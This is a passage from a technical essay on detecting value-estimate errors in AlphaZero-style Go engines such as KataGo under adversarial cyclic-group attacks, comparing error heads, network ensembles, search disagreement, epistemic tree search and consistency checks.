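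If an ordinary fight typically produces a gap of 0.5, or 0.25 when squared, and the alarm threshold is just above that, the perfect head's output would cross it about seven turns before the flip. Wang and colleagues found that the victim's last chance to win comes 6.4 to 8.4 moves before the capture on average, depending on the amount of search. The win probability often collapses one move before the capture, so the last chance comes roughly five to seven turns before this flip. A perfect head would therefore raise the alarm at about the last moment when the warning was still useful, and in many games too late.

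A longer horizon would help with this. If the 50-turn target uses a λ of 0.98, a flip after 20 turns leaves a squared gap of 1.71, compared with 0.003 for the 6-turn target. KataGo's documentation describes error heads only for the short horizon. One reason to prefer the short horizon is that most even games swing in one player's favor within 50 turns, so a long-horizon error head would predict large errors in many normal positions. It might still be useful as an alarm if the program used it only when the win probability was above, say, 98%, where a large predicted error is much more unusual.

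### Why the real head would probably do worse

The calculation assumes that the error head can predict a collapse that the value prediction misses. In KataGo, both predictions come from the same network and use the same internal features. If those features indicated that a ring would die in three turns, training would also have lowered the value prediction. Training corrects value errors that the network can fully predict, so the error head is left with positions where the features indicate risk but not the outcome.

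Suppose that the network recognises some kind of ring-shaped group, and that the value flips after three turns in one out of ten such positions. The best short-term prediction is then 0.87, which corresponds to a win probability of 93%, and the best error estimate is 0.12, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.34. An error that large would be a clear reason for caution. If only one position in a thousand flips, the best prediction is 0.98 and the best error estimate is 0.001, which is too small to trigger any alarm.

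The real frequency was probably very low before Wu intervened. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 explanation of the attack, he guesses that large rings not already safe for other reasons occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. The ring also has to die, and the opponent in self-play has little reason to attack a group that it too rates as safe.

A more fundamental problem is that the error head's training targets come from search. If search makes the same mistake as the network, G(t) stays at 0.98 along with the prediction, the recorded gap is zero, and the error head learns to predict little error in positions like this one. Search does make this mistake. Wang and colleagues show a game in which KataGo left the ring vulnerable while using 10 million visits, and Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that won 56% of games against a May 2024 network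 using 65,536 visits per move. Self-play searches far less deeply than either because it has to produce millions of games. The error head therefore measures the network's disagreement with a fairly short search a few turns later, and there is almost no disagreement when that search also misjudges the ring until just before the capture.

The way KataGo plays these games also suggests that its predicted error is low. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes how the program plays elsewhere on the board while its ring is under attack, often choosing the small, slack moves that such engines play when far ahead. An experienced player, commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, likewise observes that victims don't appear to respond to any danger during the long period when the adversary's position is still lost. If the network evaluates the ring as settled,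 the predicted error should be low, as it is in other settled positions. But the position also contains surrounded groups that are running short of liberties. The best reason to measure the head's output is that it may have learned to react to such features in general, in which case the output could rise even though the value estimate stays at 99%.

### When low predicted error makes things worse

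If KataGo's predicted error is low in cyclic positions, weighting playouts by that estimate could make mistakes in the search harder to correct. This is an inference from how the method works, and there seems to be no published test of it.

Suppose 100 playouts explore what happens to the ring. Ninety end in positions where the network's evaluation still doesn't reflect the danger, with a value of 0.98 and a predicted error of 0.05. The other ten end in the middle of the capture, with a value of −0.9 and a predicted error of 0.5. With equal weights, the average is 0.79, a win probability of 90%, which the supervising program can detect as a drop from 99%. With the illustrative weights of 3.1 for the first group and 0.47 for the second, the average is 0.95, a win probability of 97%.

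The effect depends on where the playouts stop. Once the stones are off the board, the network can evaluate the position correctly and confidently, and playouts that reach that point count for as much as the mistaken ones. So the weighting would do harm mainly in the turns just before the capture becomes obvious, when a warning would still help. KataGo's configuration file has a setting that switches the weighting off, so a tester could replay the same adversary against the same network with and without the weighting and compare how early the estimate falls.

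### What training on cyclic positions could change

Wu now starts a small share of self-play games from positions that already contain ring-shaped groups. After two months, he reported that the network's policy and value predictions had shifted dramatically in many of these positions, though some tactical cases were harder to learn than others. He did not mention the error heads, but their training target suggests how their predictions should change.

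At first the network would learn that rings are dangerous, but not which ones. If half of them collapse within three turns, the best value prediction is 0.41 and the best error estimate is 0.32, a few hundred times higher than when one in a thousand collapses. Later, as the network learns which rings will collapse, its predictions improve and the error estimate should fall again.

A low predicted error could then mean either that the network has learned the position properly or that an adversary has found a kind of ring that the network and its search still evaluate as safe. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a newly trained cyclic adversary beat a December 2023 network that had trained on such positions in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Deeper search corrected many of the mistakes in this case, so the head could at least learn from such errors if self-play searched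 deeply enough to find them.

*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (2025) starts extra self-play variations from the positions that score highest on a measure of uncertainty. KataGo's predicted error, a different measure, could be used in a similar way to choose which positions to train on next. This should work for positions that the network finds difficult, but it would miss confident mistakes. The cyclic positions came instead from an adversary and from people who had learned its trick. Wu's 2021 advice to users for finding gaps in KataGo's knowledge also didn't rely on the network's confidence. He told them to look for moves that the search takes unusually long to find and that make the evaluation jump once it finds them.

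### The measurement that would settle it

No one appears to have published measurements of the error heads on adversarial positions. The release notes cover playing strength, Wu's comments cover the policy and value predictions, and Tseng and colleagues report win rates in their main experiments. The test would take little work, because the adversarial games are available for download and KataGo prints the error heads' outputs.

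A tester would run the network on every position of perhaps a few hundred cyclic games and record `rawStWrError` and `rawStScoreError`. The test would focus on positions from the start of the ring up to the victim's last chance to save it, since a rise in estimated error after that comes too late. The tester would compare these with self-play positions from the same stage of the game where the network also gives a win probability above 99%. Without the win-probability restriction, the detector could look better or worse than it is because close games contain more fights.

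Wu found that the false evaluation disappears when he edits the board so that the ring no longer closes, even if the group inside remains surrounded. This allows an even better comparison, in which a tester measures the predicted error on both versions of each position. If it is clearly higher for the closed ring, the network has some internal signal of the problem that its win probability doesn't reflect, and an alarm could use that signal. If it is equally high for both, the surrounding fight is causing the high output, and the same alarm would go off in many games that the network evaluates correctly. If it is low for both, the error head fails to detect the mistake in the value estimate.

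The tester should report the share of games in which the alarm goes off before the last chance, using a threshold that gives at most about one false alarm in ten normal games. They should repeat the test for a network from before the cyclic training, for a recent network, and for an adversary trained against the recent network, because a head that reacts only to the rings it was trained on would fail on the next variant.

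## Disagreement between several networks

KataGo's error head uses the same network as the value estimate it checks, so both go wrong when the network lacks a feature that matters. To build an ensemble instead, a developer trains several networks separately, say five, runs all of them on the current position, and uses the spread of their value estimates as the detector score.

### Why separately trained networks diverge

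Each network starts from different random weights, and many functions fit a finite set of training positions about equally well. The networks learn nearly the same values where training positions are plentiful enough to constrain them, but elsewhere each network's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build their detector on a result from the 1990s that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data. But an ensemble may not show this uncertainty. If all the networks tend to extrapolate in the same direction, they can agree in a region where none of them has any data.

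### Measuring the disagreement

For N networks with value estimates v₁ to v_N, the mean and variance are

μ = (1/N) · Σ v_i, σ² = (1/N) · Σ (v_i − μ)².

The standard deviation σ is on the same scale as the values. Here are two positions, with win probabilities from five networks:

| Win probabilities | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.984 | 0.008 |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.215 |

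In the second row, the differences from the mean are 0.26, −0.34, 0.06, −0.14 and 0.16. Their squares average 0.0464, so the standard deviation is 0.215. An alarm with a threshold of 0.1 would go off only for the second position. It would also go off for the first if one network detected a danger that the others missed. For example, replacing the 0.97 in the first row with 0.10 raises that row's standard deviation to 0.355.

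Policies can be compared too. If p_i(a) is the probability that network i gives to move a, and p̄(a) is the average over the networks, a common measure is

J = (1/N) · Σ_i Σ_a p_i(a) · ln(p_i(a) / p̄(a)).

J is zero when all the policies are identical. With two networks and two candidate moves, J is 0.37 if one network gives the moves 90% and 10% and the other gives them 10% and 90%. If both give 50% and 50%, J is zero, even though neither network favours a move. J is likely to cause false alarms in Go, because a player who is far ahead often has dozens of winning moves, and networks can prefer different ones without disagreeing about the result.

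### Spread of outcomes and spread of opinions

Some agents have a distributional value output, which gives a probability for each possible return instead of only the average. Lc0's separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss are a small example. A wide distribution means the network predicts varied results, which is mostly aleatoric uncertainty. Sedlmeier and colleagues decided against this approach because they wanted to detect uncertainty in the model itself.

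For a game that ends in a win or a loss, the two kinds of uncertainty add up exactly:

μ(1 − μ) = (1/N) · Σ v_i(1 − v_i) + σ².

The left side is the variance of the result if the mean estimate is right. The first term on the right is the average variance that the individual networks predict, and σ² is the disagreement between them. In the second position above, 0.230 = 0.184 + 0.046. If all five networks had given 0.64, the total would still be 0.230, but the disagreement would be zero. A single distributional network can't distinguish these two cases.

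In practice, disagreement between networks separates epistemic uncertainty from irreducible noise less cleanly. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) treats the variance across an ensemble of critics, which are networks that estimate future reward, as epistemic, but cautions that variance alone doesn't distinguish irreducible noise from a real shift in the environment. Noisy training results can leave networks with somewhat different values even in familiar states, so a tester has to set the threshold relative to the usual disagreement for that game.

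### What the variants cost

Fully independent networks take the most computing of any option. Training the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked took over 15,000 days of computing on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, so training five would take over 75,000 days. Running five networks once per move, on the current position only, adds little computing to a search of thousands of visits. Running them at every position in the search tree makes the whole search take about five times as much computing.

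Bootstrapped heads avoid most of this. The networks share their hidden layers and differ only in the final part, the head. A random mask determines which heads learn from each training example. Sedlmeier and colleagues used ten heads and trained each one on any given example with a probability of either 70% or 100%. At 100%, the heads differ only because they start with different weights.

Heads that share layers also share any errors made in those layers. If KataGo counts a ring's liberties several times, as David Wu suspects, and does so in the shared layers, all ten heads receive the same wrong count.

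Randomised prior functions add the output of a fixed random network to each head. During training, each head learns to cancel this output where there are data. Elsewhere the output remains, so the heads disagree if it differs from head to head. In an ordinary ensemble, the starting weights have to provide this variety and also be a good starting point for learning.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and the Monte Carlo version keeps doing so afterward. The program evaluates the same state many times and uses the variance of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. A related method, DropConnect, switches off individual weights instead of units.

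| Variant | Training cost | Cost of evaluating one state |
|---|---|---|
| N independent networks | N full runs | N evaluations |
| Bootstrapped heads | About one run | About one evaluation |
| Heads with randomised priors | About one run | One evaluation plus the fixed random network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run, with dropout | Many evaluations (40 or 80 in Sedlmeier and colleagues' tests) |

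### Tests in reinforcement learning

Sedlmeier and colleagues tested agents in two environments. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal in a small grid of two rooms, and they gradually shifted the start and goal positions. In the second, LunarLander, the agent had to land a simulated rocket on a pad, which they moved further and further from its training position. They scored each detector by F1, the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and the share of alarms that are correct.

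In the grid, detectors with bootstrapped heads scored between 0.674 for the smallest shift and 0.958 for the largest shift scored. Randomised priors gave the best result in LunarLander, 0.903. Dropout scored much lower, from 0.020 to 0.738 in the grid and from 0.280 to 0.484 in LunarLander. Sedlmeier and colleagues point to an explanation from image classification, where dropout gives less varied predictions than an ensemble and reduces the network's capacity.

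If half the test states are OOD, a detector that always raises the alarm has an F1 of 0.667, so 0.674, one of the lower scores, is hardly an improvement. The threshold was also low, at one standard deviation above the average uncertainty in training. If the uncertainties were normally distributed, about 16% of in-distribution states would exceed it, causing about 24 false alarms in a game with 150 decisions. More encouragingly, the agent's reward fell as the uncertainty from the bootstrapped heads rose, so the signal tracked poor performance as well as unfamiliarity.

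In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed physical quantities such as gravity in the agent's environment and kept the altered versions in which the trained agent failed. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993, with the pole at four times its normal length. In Pendulum, its best was 0.619, compared with 0.727 for dropout. These are the best results over many altered versions, so typical performance was probably lower.

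More recently, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander with nine kinds of injected fault, including sensor noise, delayed observations and a stuck engine control. It compared each detector's score after the fault with its score at the same time step in a matching run without one. Ensemble disagreement ranked fourth, with a mean AUROC of 0.720, and was not the best detector for any fault.

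The networks in that ensemble predicted the next state, not the value. The top detector, with a mean AUROC of 0.874, also used an ensemble that predicted the next state, but it measured how far the predictions were from the real next state. This probably explains part of its lead, since networks that are all wrong in the same way still produce a large prediction error. A Go program can't check its value estimates like this during play, because the result is known only at the end of the game.

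Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the comparison to six environments and fifteen detectors, again including ensembles. The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.958, measures how well each observed transition fits two learned models. They recommend a simpler version with a single model that predicts forward, so a good detector of changed physics doesn't need to measure disagreement.

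The rules of Go never change, so a model that predicts the board after a given move would always be right. Sedlmeier and colleagues' tests are closer to the problem in Go because they measured disagreement about value. But none of these tests involved an opponent trained to exploit the agent.

### When all the networks are wrong

If the correct value is z, the average squared error of the networks splits into two parts:

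(1/N) · Σ (v_i − z)² = σ² + (μ − z)².

An ensemble measures only σ². Comparing the networks doesn't reveal the other part of their average squared error, which is the squared error of their average prediction. Suppose the five networks in the first example evaluate a position with a doomed ring, where the correct value is 0. Their average squared error is 0.968, of which σ² accounts for 0.00006.

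Go engines seem to share this mistake. Wu manually ran three other AlphaZero-type programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, on particular test positions and reported that their policies and values all misjudge cyclic groups as badly as KataGo's do. This check was informal, but results from games support it. According to Wang and colleagues, people have used the cyclic attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. Pelrine beat Leela Zero running at 100,000 visits.

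All these engines probably use convolutional networks, which build up their evaluation from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu suggested that this encourages the networks to learn a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, which fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. It learned only from its own self-play games, so it shared neither its design nor its training games with KataGo. The cyclic attack still worked, and an adversary fine-tuned against the transformer agent won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The agent misjudged cyclic positions even on 11-by-11 boards.

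That agent seems to share another weakness with earlier Go programs. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes a game the agent lost to the professional Ryan Li after making a mistake in the "flying dagger", a complicated corner pattern. KataGo had trained on hand-made positions to correct this weakness, but the transformer's training data did not include them. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests that separate training runs can develop the same weaknesses without copying from each other.

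Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since an agent may have little incentive to explore when its only opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way. For this reason, five networks trained through self-play could all learn that rings are safe.

### Why the attack transfers poorly

Without further training, the adversary that nearly always beat KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and 2.5% against the transformer agent at 512 visits. This seems to contradict the idea that the engines share the error, because one might then expect the adversary to win more often.

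For the adversary to win, the victim has to do more than misjudge the final position. It also has to help build the ring and then go many moves without saving it by accident. The adversary's search predicts the victim's replies with KataGo's network, so its predictions are repeatedly wrong against another engine. An experienced Go player who watched the games thought that the adversary had memorised sequences that work against KataGo. Even after reaching a winning position, the adversary often made mistakes that KataGo happened not to punish. Another engine that also misjudges the position may still refute the attack by choosing a different move for unrelated reasons.

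An attack can have a low win rate against another engine even if both engines give every position the same value, and so make the same value errors, because small differences in move choice add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack depends on 20 moves by the victim, and the other engine makes each of them with a probability of 87%. The whole sequence then succeeds in about 6% of games.

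The few wins are a sign of a shared flaw, because the adversary plays at a beginner's level and should almost never beat a superhuman program. To find out whether an ensemble would flag a position, one has to compare all the engines' values for that position, as Wu did, rather than the adversary's win rates against each engine.

The same caution applies to old versions of KataGo, which are convenient ensemble members because the project publishes them. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the latest network also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. They take this as a sign that different versions have different weaknesses. An early version might value the ring differently, or it might just play moves that the adversary wasn't trained to handle.

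### What could make the errors independent

If five networks each misjudge 1% of positions, all five are wrong in one position in ten billion when their errors are independent, but in 1% of positions when they misjudge the same ones. A disagreement alarm can catch only the errors that at least one network doesn't make, so pairing KataGo with a second network that repeats 90% of its mistakes gives a true-positive rate of at most 10%, however low the threshold.

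Training networks on different data can make them disagree much more if the data contain the right positions. In the pass attack, the adversary's network had trained on games against the victim and expected the victim to lose, while the victim's network was nearly certain of winning. The standard deviation of the two predictions would have been about 0.49. So networks in Go can make very different errors, but the adversary's network came from an attack that someone had already found. A KataGo network hardened by training on cyclic positions should likewise disagree with an older one on the original cyclic attack, though attackers can train against the hardened network too.

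Data from human games may not help much with rings. Wu estimates that notable cases occur only every few years in top professional play, so a network trained on human games would rarely see one either.

Changing the training objective also leaves the data unchanged. KataGo already learns to predict which player will own each point on the board, using the same games from which it learns to predict the winner. Different scoring rules might have helped against the pass attack but not against the cyclic attack, because a ring of stones without liberties is captured under any common set of rules.

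A more promising approach is to change the opponents. For future work, Tseng and colleagues suggest training a population of agents with a method such as policy-space response oracles, which repeatedly adds agents trained to beat the existing ones. Some of those agents might discover the cyclic attack on their own and so supply the games that ordinary self-play lacks. Tseng and colleagues did not test this defence, and it could also give every agent the same new blind spot, so a tester would still have to measure how often the agents are wrong about the same positions.

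## Checking a value against search and against itself

A supervising program can check an AlphaZero-style engine's value estimates in two ways without a second network. Before each move, the engine evaluates thousands of later positions, and the program can compare these evaluations with the network's first estimate to find where they differ. This takes almost no extra computation, because the engine needs the evaluations anyway to choose a move. The program can also give the network the same position in another form, such as a rotated board, and test whether the value changes.

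### The gap between the first value and the searched one

Let v(s) be the network's value for a position before any search, V(c) the average value that the search has found beneath a continuation c, and N(c) the number of visits to it, with all values from the same player's point of view. The observed error is

e(s) = v(s) − Σ N(c) · V(c) / Σ N(c).

Suppose the network values a position at 0.6. The search makes 80 visits to a continuation worth 0.1 and 20 to one worth −0.4. The searched average is 0, so the observed error is 0.6, and the first estimate was probably far too high. The engine measures this gap by searching, whereas KataGo's error heads are trained to predict a similar gap in advance.

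KataGo uses these gaps to correct other evaluations in the same tree. If the network misjudges a corner fight, it will probably repeat the error in thousands of continuations, because the fight stays on the board while play goes on elsewhere. Its method, subtree value bias correction, groups positions by the local pattern around the latest move and averages their observed errors. When the same pattern appears in another branch, the search shifts the network's value to offset part of that average. KataGo's release notes report a gain of 20 to 50 Elo for searches of a few thousand playouts. David Wu's earlier forum announcement, *KataGo v1.7.0 is released*, gave "maybe" 20 to 60. Stockfish 18 has a comparable feature, "Correction History", which adjusts evaluations using patterns found during the search.

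These gains suggest that a network's errors recur within a single tree and that search often exposes them. But the correction cannot fix an error if the search agrees with the network, as it does in most cyclic positions.

### Disagreement among playouts

An average can hide a few bad playouts. If 99 playouts return 0.98 and one returns −0.9, the average is 0.96, which means a 98% chance of winning. The standard deviation is 0.19, compared with zero if all 100 had returned 0.98. With five bad playouts, the average falls to 0.89 and the standard deviation rises to 0.41. The standard deviation therefore responds sooner than the average when the search begins to find a problem.

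An alarm based on the spread of search values also reacts to harmless variation. The search tries some bad moves for the engine, and the playouts beneath them return low values that don't matter because the engine won't play those moves. The alarm should therefore measure the spread only beneath the move the engine intends to play, where low values come from replies the opponent could choose or from later mistakes by the engine.

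KataGo can also report the standard deviation of its ownership predictions across the search, which shows where on the board the playouts differ. A ring in danger should appear as a patch of points whose predicted owner varies between playouts. This would be more specific than a single number for the whole position, but there seems to be no published test of it on cyclic games. The patch can also appear only if some playouts reach positions where the network no longer treats the ring as safe.

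### When search changes the move

The network's policy p and the searched policy π can differ as well. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020), a study of ways to measure network strength and detect cheating, calls the disparity the search gap and measures it in two ways. The hit rate is how often the search ends up choosing the move that the network ranked first. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

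D(p ‖ π) = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / π(a)).

The study measured this after 100,000 visits in randomly chosen positions from 915 strong amateur games. The divergence becomes infinite if the search never visits a move to which the network gives some probability. Swapping p and π avoids this, because the network gives every legal move at least a tiny probability. The swapped version also picks out blind spots better. For example, if the network gives a move 0.1% and the search raises it to 90%, with one other move taking the rest, D(π ‖ p) is 5.9 while D(p ‖ π) is 2.3.

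Self-play training can use the same divergence to select its examples. KataGo's policy surprise weighting samples a position more often when the searched policy differs strongly from the network's. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess version that draws 70% of its samples according to surprise and 30% uniformly, with surprise capped at 2.0 so that a few extreme positions do not dominate. It includes uniform draws because surprise can also come from search noise or from training targets that an older network produced.

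An alarm based on policy surprise would have the same problem with noise. It could also go off needlessly when an engine is far ahead, because search may switch from one winning move to another, which produces a large divergence without any error in the value. The surprise is more worrying if the move the network originally ranked first turns out to lose.

In *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training*, search left the best move unchanged in 62% of positions. When deeper search did change it, 79% of the new best moves came from the top three runners-up. So search mostly reorders moves that already ranked highly, and a move the network rates very low is much less likely to become the best move.

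### The label change rate

That work also proposes a measure of uncertainty about results, the label change rate. A label here is the game result from which the value estimate learns. The rate is the probability that two independent games played on from the same position have different results. If one side wins a share w of such games, and there are no draws, the rate is

2 · w · (1 − w),

which is 0.5 for an even position and about 0.02 when one side wins 99% of the time.

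Playing every position out many times would take far too much computation, so the method starts with an estimate and updates it by Bayesian inference as results come in. The root-mean-square difference between its estimates and the measured rates was 0.02. During self-play, the program returns to positions with a high rate, tries runner-up moves there, and combines the results of the variations into a less noisy label. Ten variations per game worked best. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* reports that sample efficiency (how much the agent learns from a given amount of self-play) rose by 58.5% early in training on a 9-by-9 board and by 47.3% late in training on a 19-by-19 board.

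The gains come from the whole procedure, so they don't show how much choosing positions by their label change rate contributed. The rate has a more basic limitation as a detector score, because it measures how much results vary in games between copies of the agent. If neither copy attacks the ring, the side that owns it wins every time and the rate is near zero, even if that side would lose the ring against another opponent.

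### Carrying epistemic uncertainty up the tree

Ordinary search averages the values of the positions it reaches and takes no account of how reliable each one is. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, attach an epistemic variance to each evaluation and pass it up the tree with the value. For a playout that ends d moves later in a newly added position, the variance is

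Σ γ^(2j) · Var(R_j) + γ^(2d) · Var(V_leaf).

R_j is the predicted reward at step j, V_leaf is the network's value for the new position, and γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. In Go the rules are known and nothing is scored before the end, so only the second term remains. Even with exact rules, the value is still uncertain because the network learned it from a limited set of games.

For each move, the method then averages the standard deviations of all the playouts beneath it:

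U(a) = (1/N) · Σ u_i.

Suppose 90 playouts end in familiar positions with a standard deviation of 0.05 and 10 end in unfamiliar ones with a standard deviation of 0.6, so U is 0.105. If the errors were independent, they would largely cancel, and the uncertainty of the average would be only 0.02. Oren and colleagues don't assume independence, because every evaluation comes from the same network. U is an upper limit that holds even if all the errors point the same way, which makes it better suited to an alarm than the usual formula, in which more visits always mean more certainty.

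The search adds β · U(a) to the value of each move. A positive β directs the agent towards uncertain positions so that it can learn from them, and a negative β makes it cautious. Oren and colleagues tested a positive β in a programming task that rewards only a correct program, and in Deep Sea, a grid whose only large reward is in a far corner. In Deep Sea, agents that carried uncertainty through the search learned faster than otherwise equivalent agents that estimated it without search. With a learned model of the environment, only two runs of the agents that estimated uncertainty without search solved a grid of size 40, and none solved size 50. Search can improve an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, at least where new states are easy to recognise.

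The evidence from board games is less encouraging. Vadocz (2024) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Tak, a two-player game without chance, for *Exploration When Everything Looks New*, a bachelor's thesis supervised by two of the method's inventors. The agents explored more unique positions but did not become stronger. Each setting had only one to three training runs, so the experiments could have missed a small benefit.

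The difficulty was finding a useful uncertainty estimate for each leaf. One version of the agent recorded the exact positions it had seen, but after a few moves every position was new. Another treated similar positions as the same and counted many early positions as seen although they were not in its training data. Vadocz had first tried a neural novelty score, which failed to separate seen from unseen positions even after extensive tuning. He suggests that disagreement within an ensemble would be a better source of uncertainty estimates.

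If a good source existed, epistemic search could give an earlier warning than a score for the current position alone. Vadocz points out that a familiar position may lead to unfamiliar ones, and the search can pass this information back. In a cyclic attack, the alarm might come while the ring was still forming. However, U is an average over the search's playouts, so an opponent's move that leads to unfamiliar positions but receives 1% of the visits contributes almost nothing. A search that guards against an adversary would have to give such moves more weight than their share of visits.

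### How much more search helps against the cyclic attack

The most direct test of search as a check is to give the victim more of it. Wang and colleagues did so with the original network, both as released and with the patch against early passing:

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
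| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Increasing the unpatched victim's search about 2,400-fold, to ten million visits, cut the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72%, far more than chance would explain. The win rate was 82% at one million visits, but the difference between 82% and 72% is only about 1.2 standard errors, so those two results alone don't establish that the victim does better with ten million visits than with one million. At ten million visits, a move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits throughout, and in tests against the patched victim at 4,096 visits, searching more didn't help it.

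Much less search was needed to weaken the pass attack. That adversary won 99.9% of games against the unpatched network without search, but only 15% once the victim used eight visits. A version that used more compute to simulate the victim's search as well as its network still won 88% at eight visits. The two attacks probably differ because of how far ahead the search must look. After the victim's fatal pass, the adversary only needs to pass too, and the exact result of the finished game replaces the network's mistaken value, whereas a ring may be dozens of moves from capture.

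Additional search also helped the network more after it had trained on some cyclic positions. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their adversary against a network from May 2023. The adversary won 47% of 400 games when that network searched with 4,096 visits, but 17.5% of 40 games when it used 100,000. Search seems to fix a mistake more easily when the network already evaluates part of the relevant play correctly.

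### Why the refutation stays out of sight

A search suffers from the horizon effect when a decisive consequence lies beyond the lines it explores. In an AlphaZero-style engine, the policy largely determines where that horizon is. When all moves appear equally good, the selection rule distributes visits roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities.

Suppose that capturing the ring takes five particular moves by the attacker, each with a probability of 10%, and that the victim's replies don't matter because it plays elsewhere. About one playout in 100,000 will follow the whole line. A search of 4,096 visits will probably miss it, a search of a million visits will reach it about ten times, and a search of ten million will reach it about a hundred times. If each move has a probability of 1%, only about one playout in ten billion will follow the line.

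Finding the capture a few times isn't enough either. The values change first near the end of the line, where the attacker's moves begin to look good and attract more playouts. The change then has to pass back through every earlier position, each of which already averages many reassuring visits. A playout that stops before the capture may add another mistaken value.

This account is inferred from how the search works. The win rates are consistent with it but don't show what probabilities the policy gave to the attacking moves. A tester could log those probabilities in the published games and see whether the capturing sequence was missing from the search tree or present but misjudged.

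KataGo has a rule that widens the search to untried moves when the moves it has tried turn out worse than expected. In a cyclic position, the tried moves turn out as expected, so the rule does not apply. Another feature, experimental and off by default in version 1.16.4, helps users analyse games. When the user steps forward into a line and KataGo finds a move it had overlooked, it stores the discovery, which makes its search more likely to find the tactic from earlier positions too. This feature relies on the user to step past the search horizon, whereas an alarm during play would have to look past it without that help.

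### Evaluating the same position in two forms

Some errors in an engine's values can be detected without knowing the correct values. A chess position without pawns or castling rights has the same value however one rotates the board. If an engine assigns 0.8 to the original and 0.1 to the rotated copy, at least one value is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turn this into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A tester chooses inputs whose true values must be related in a known way, then looks for cases where the engine's values violate that relation.

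They applied four such rules to Lc0, mostly with 400 network evaluations per search:

- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights should leave the value unchanged.
- Mirroring any position, so that White and Black exchange their set-ups, should leave the value unchanged for the player in the corresponding role.
- When only one move is legal, the position before it and the position after it should have the same value.
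- Playing the engine's recommended move should hardly change the value, because the engine is supposed to assume good play already.

The values run from −1 to 1, so a difference of 0.5 is 25 percentage points of expected score. The table gives the share of positions where the difference exceeded each amount.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
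| Rotations and reflections | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because its positions were random arrangements of a few pieces, which rarely occur in master games, and its test took the largest difference among seven transformations. The other rows come from a database of real games, where large failures were rare but sometimes severe. In one master game, Lc0 recommended a rook move that allowed a mating attack, and its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after that move.

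If the recommended-move check were used as an alarm, a threshold of 0.05 would set it off at about one decision in five. A threshold of 0.5 would set it off at about three decisions in 10,000, and each alarm would indicate a real contradiction.

Increasing search from 400 to 3,200 evaluations cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them. Fluri and colleagues also looked for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those with the largest inconsistency. Against Lc0 with 1,600 evaluations, it found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The failure rate in ordinary games is therefore a poor guide to what an opponent could find by looking for failures.

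### What the shared prior hides

The checks transfer only partly to Go. A player may always pass, so there are hardly any forced moves. The square board has eight rotations and reflections, and KataGo can already evaluate the current position in several of them and average the results. The spread among those values would be a useful detector score that takes little compute. The average is less informative, because an engine that averages over all eight gives every orientation the same value, whether or not that value is right.

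Rotating the board doesn't change the ring's shape, so if the network's error depends on that shape, as Wu suspects, all eight values will probably be wrong together. The recommended-move check also misses the error during the long build-up, when the value stays near 0.98 from one move to the next. It detects the error only when the estimate collapses, often one move before the capture.

The following table sets out which errors each signal should reveal, judging from how the signals work:

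| Error in the value | Gap between network and search | Spread of playouts | Rotated boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed tactic whose key moves the policy considers plausible | Yes | Yes | Only if the mistake varies with orientation |
| A value that depends on the board's orientation | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| A doomed ring whose capture a few playouts reach | Barely | Yes | Probably not |
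| A doomed ring whose capture no playout reaches | No | No | Probably not |

Every playout can also miss an error when there is no adversary, because the search uses the same network to choose its lines and to evaluate them.

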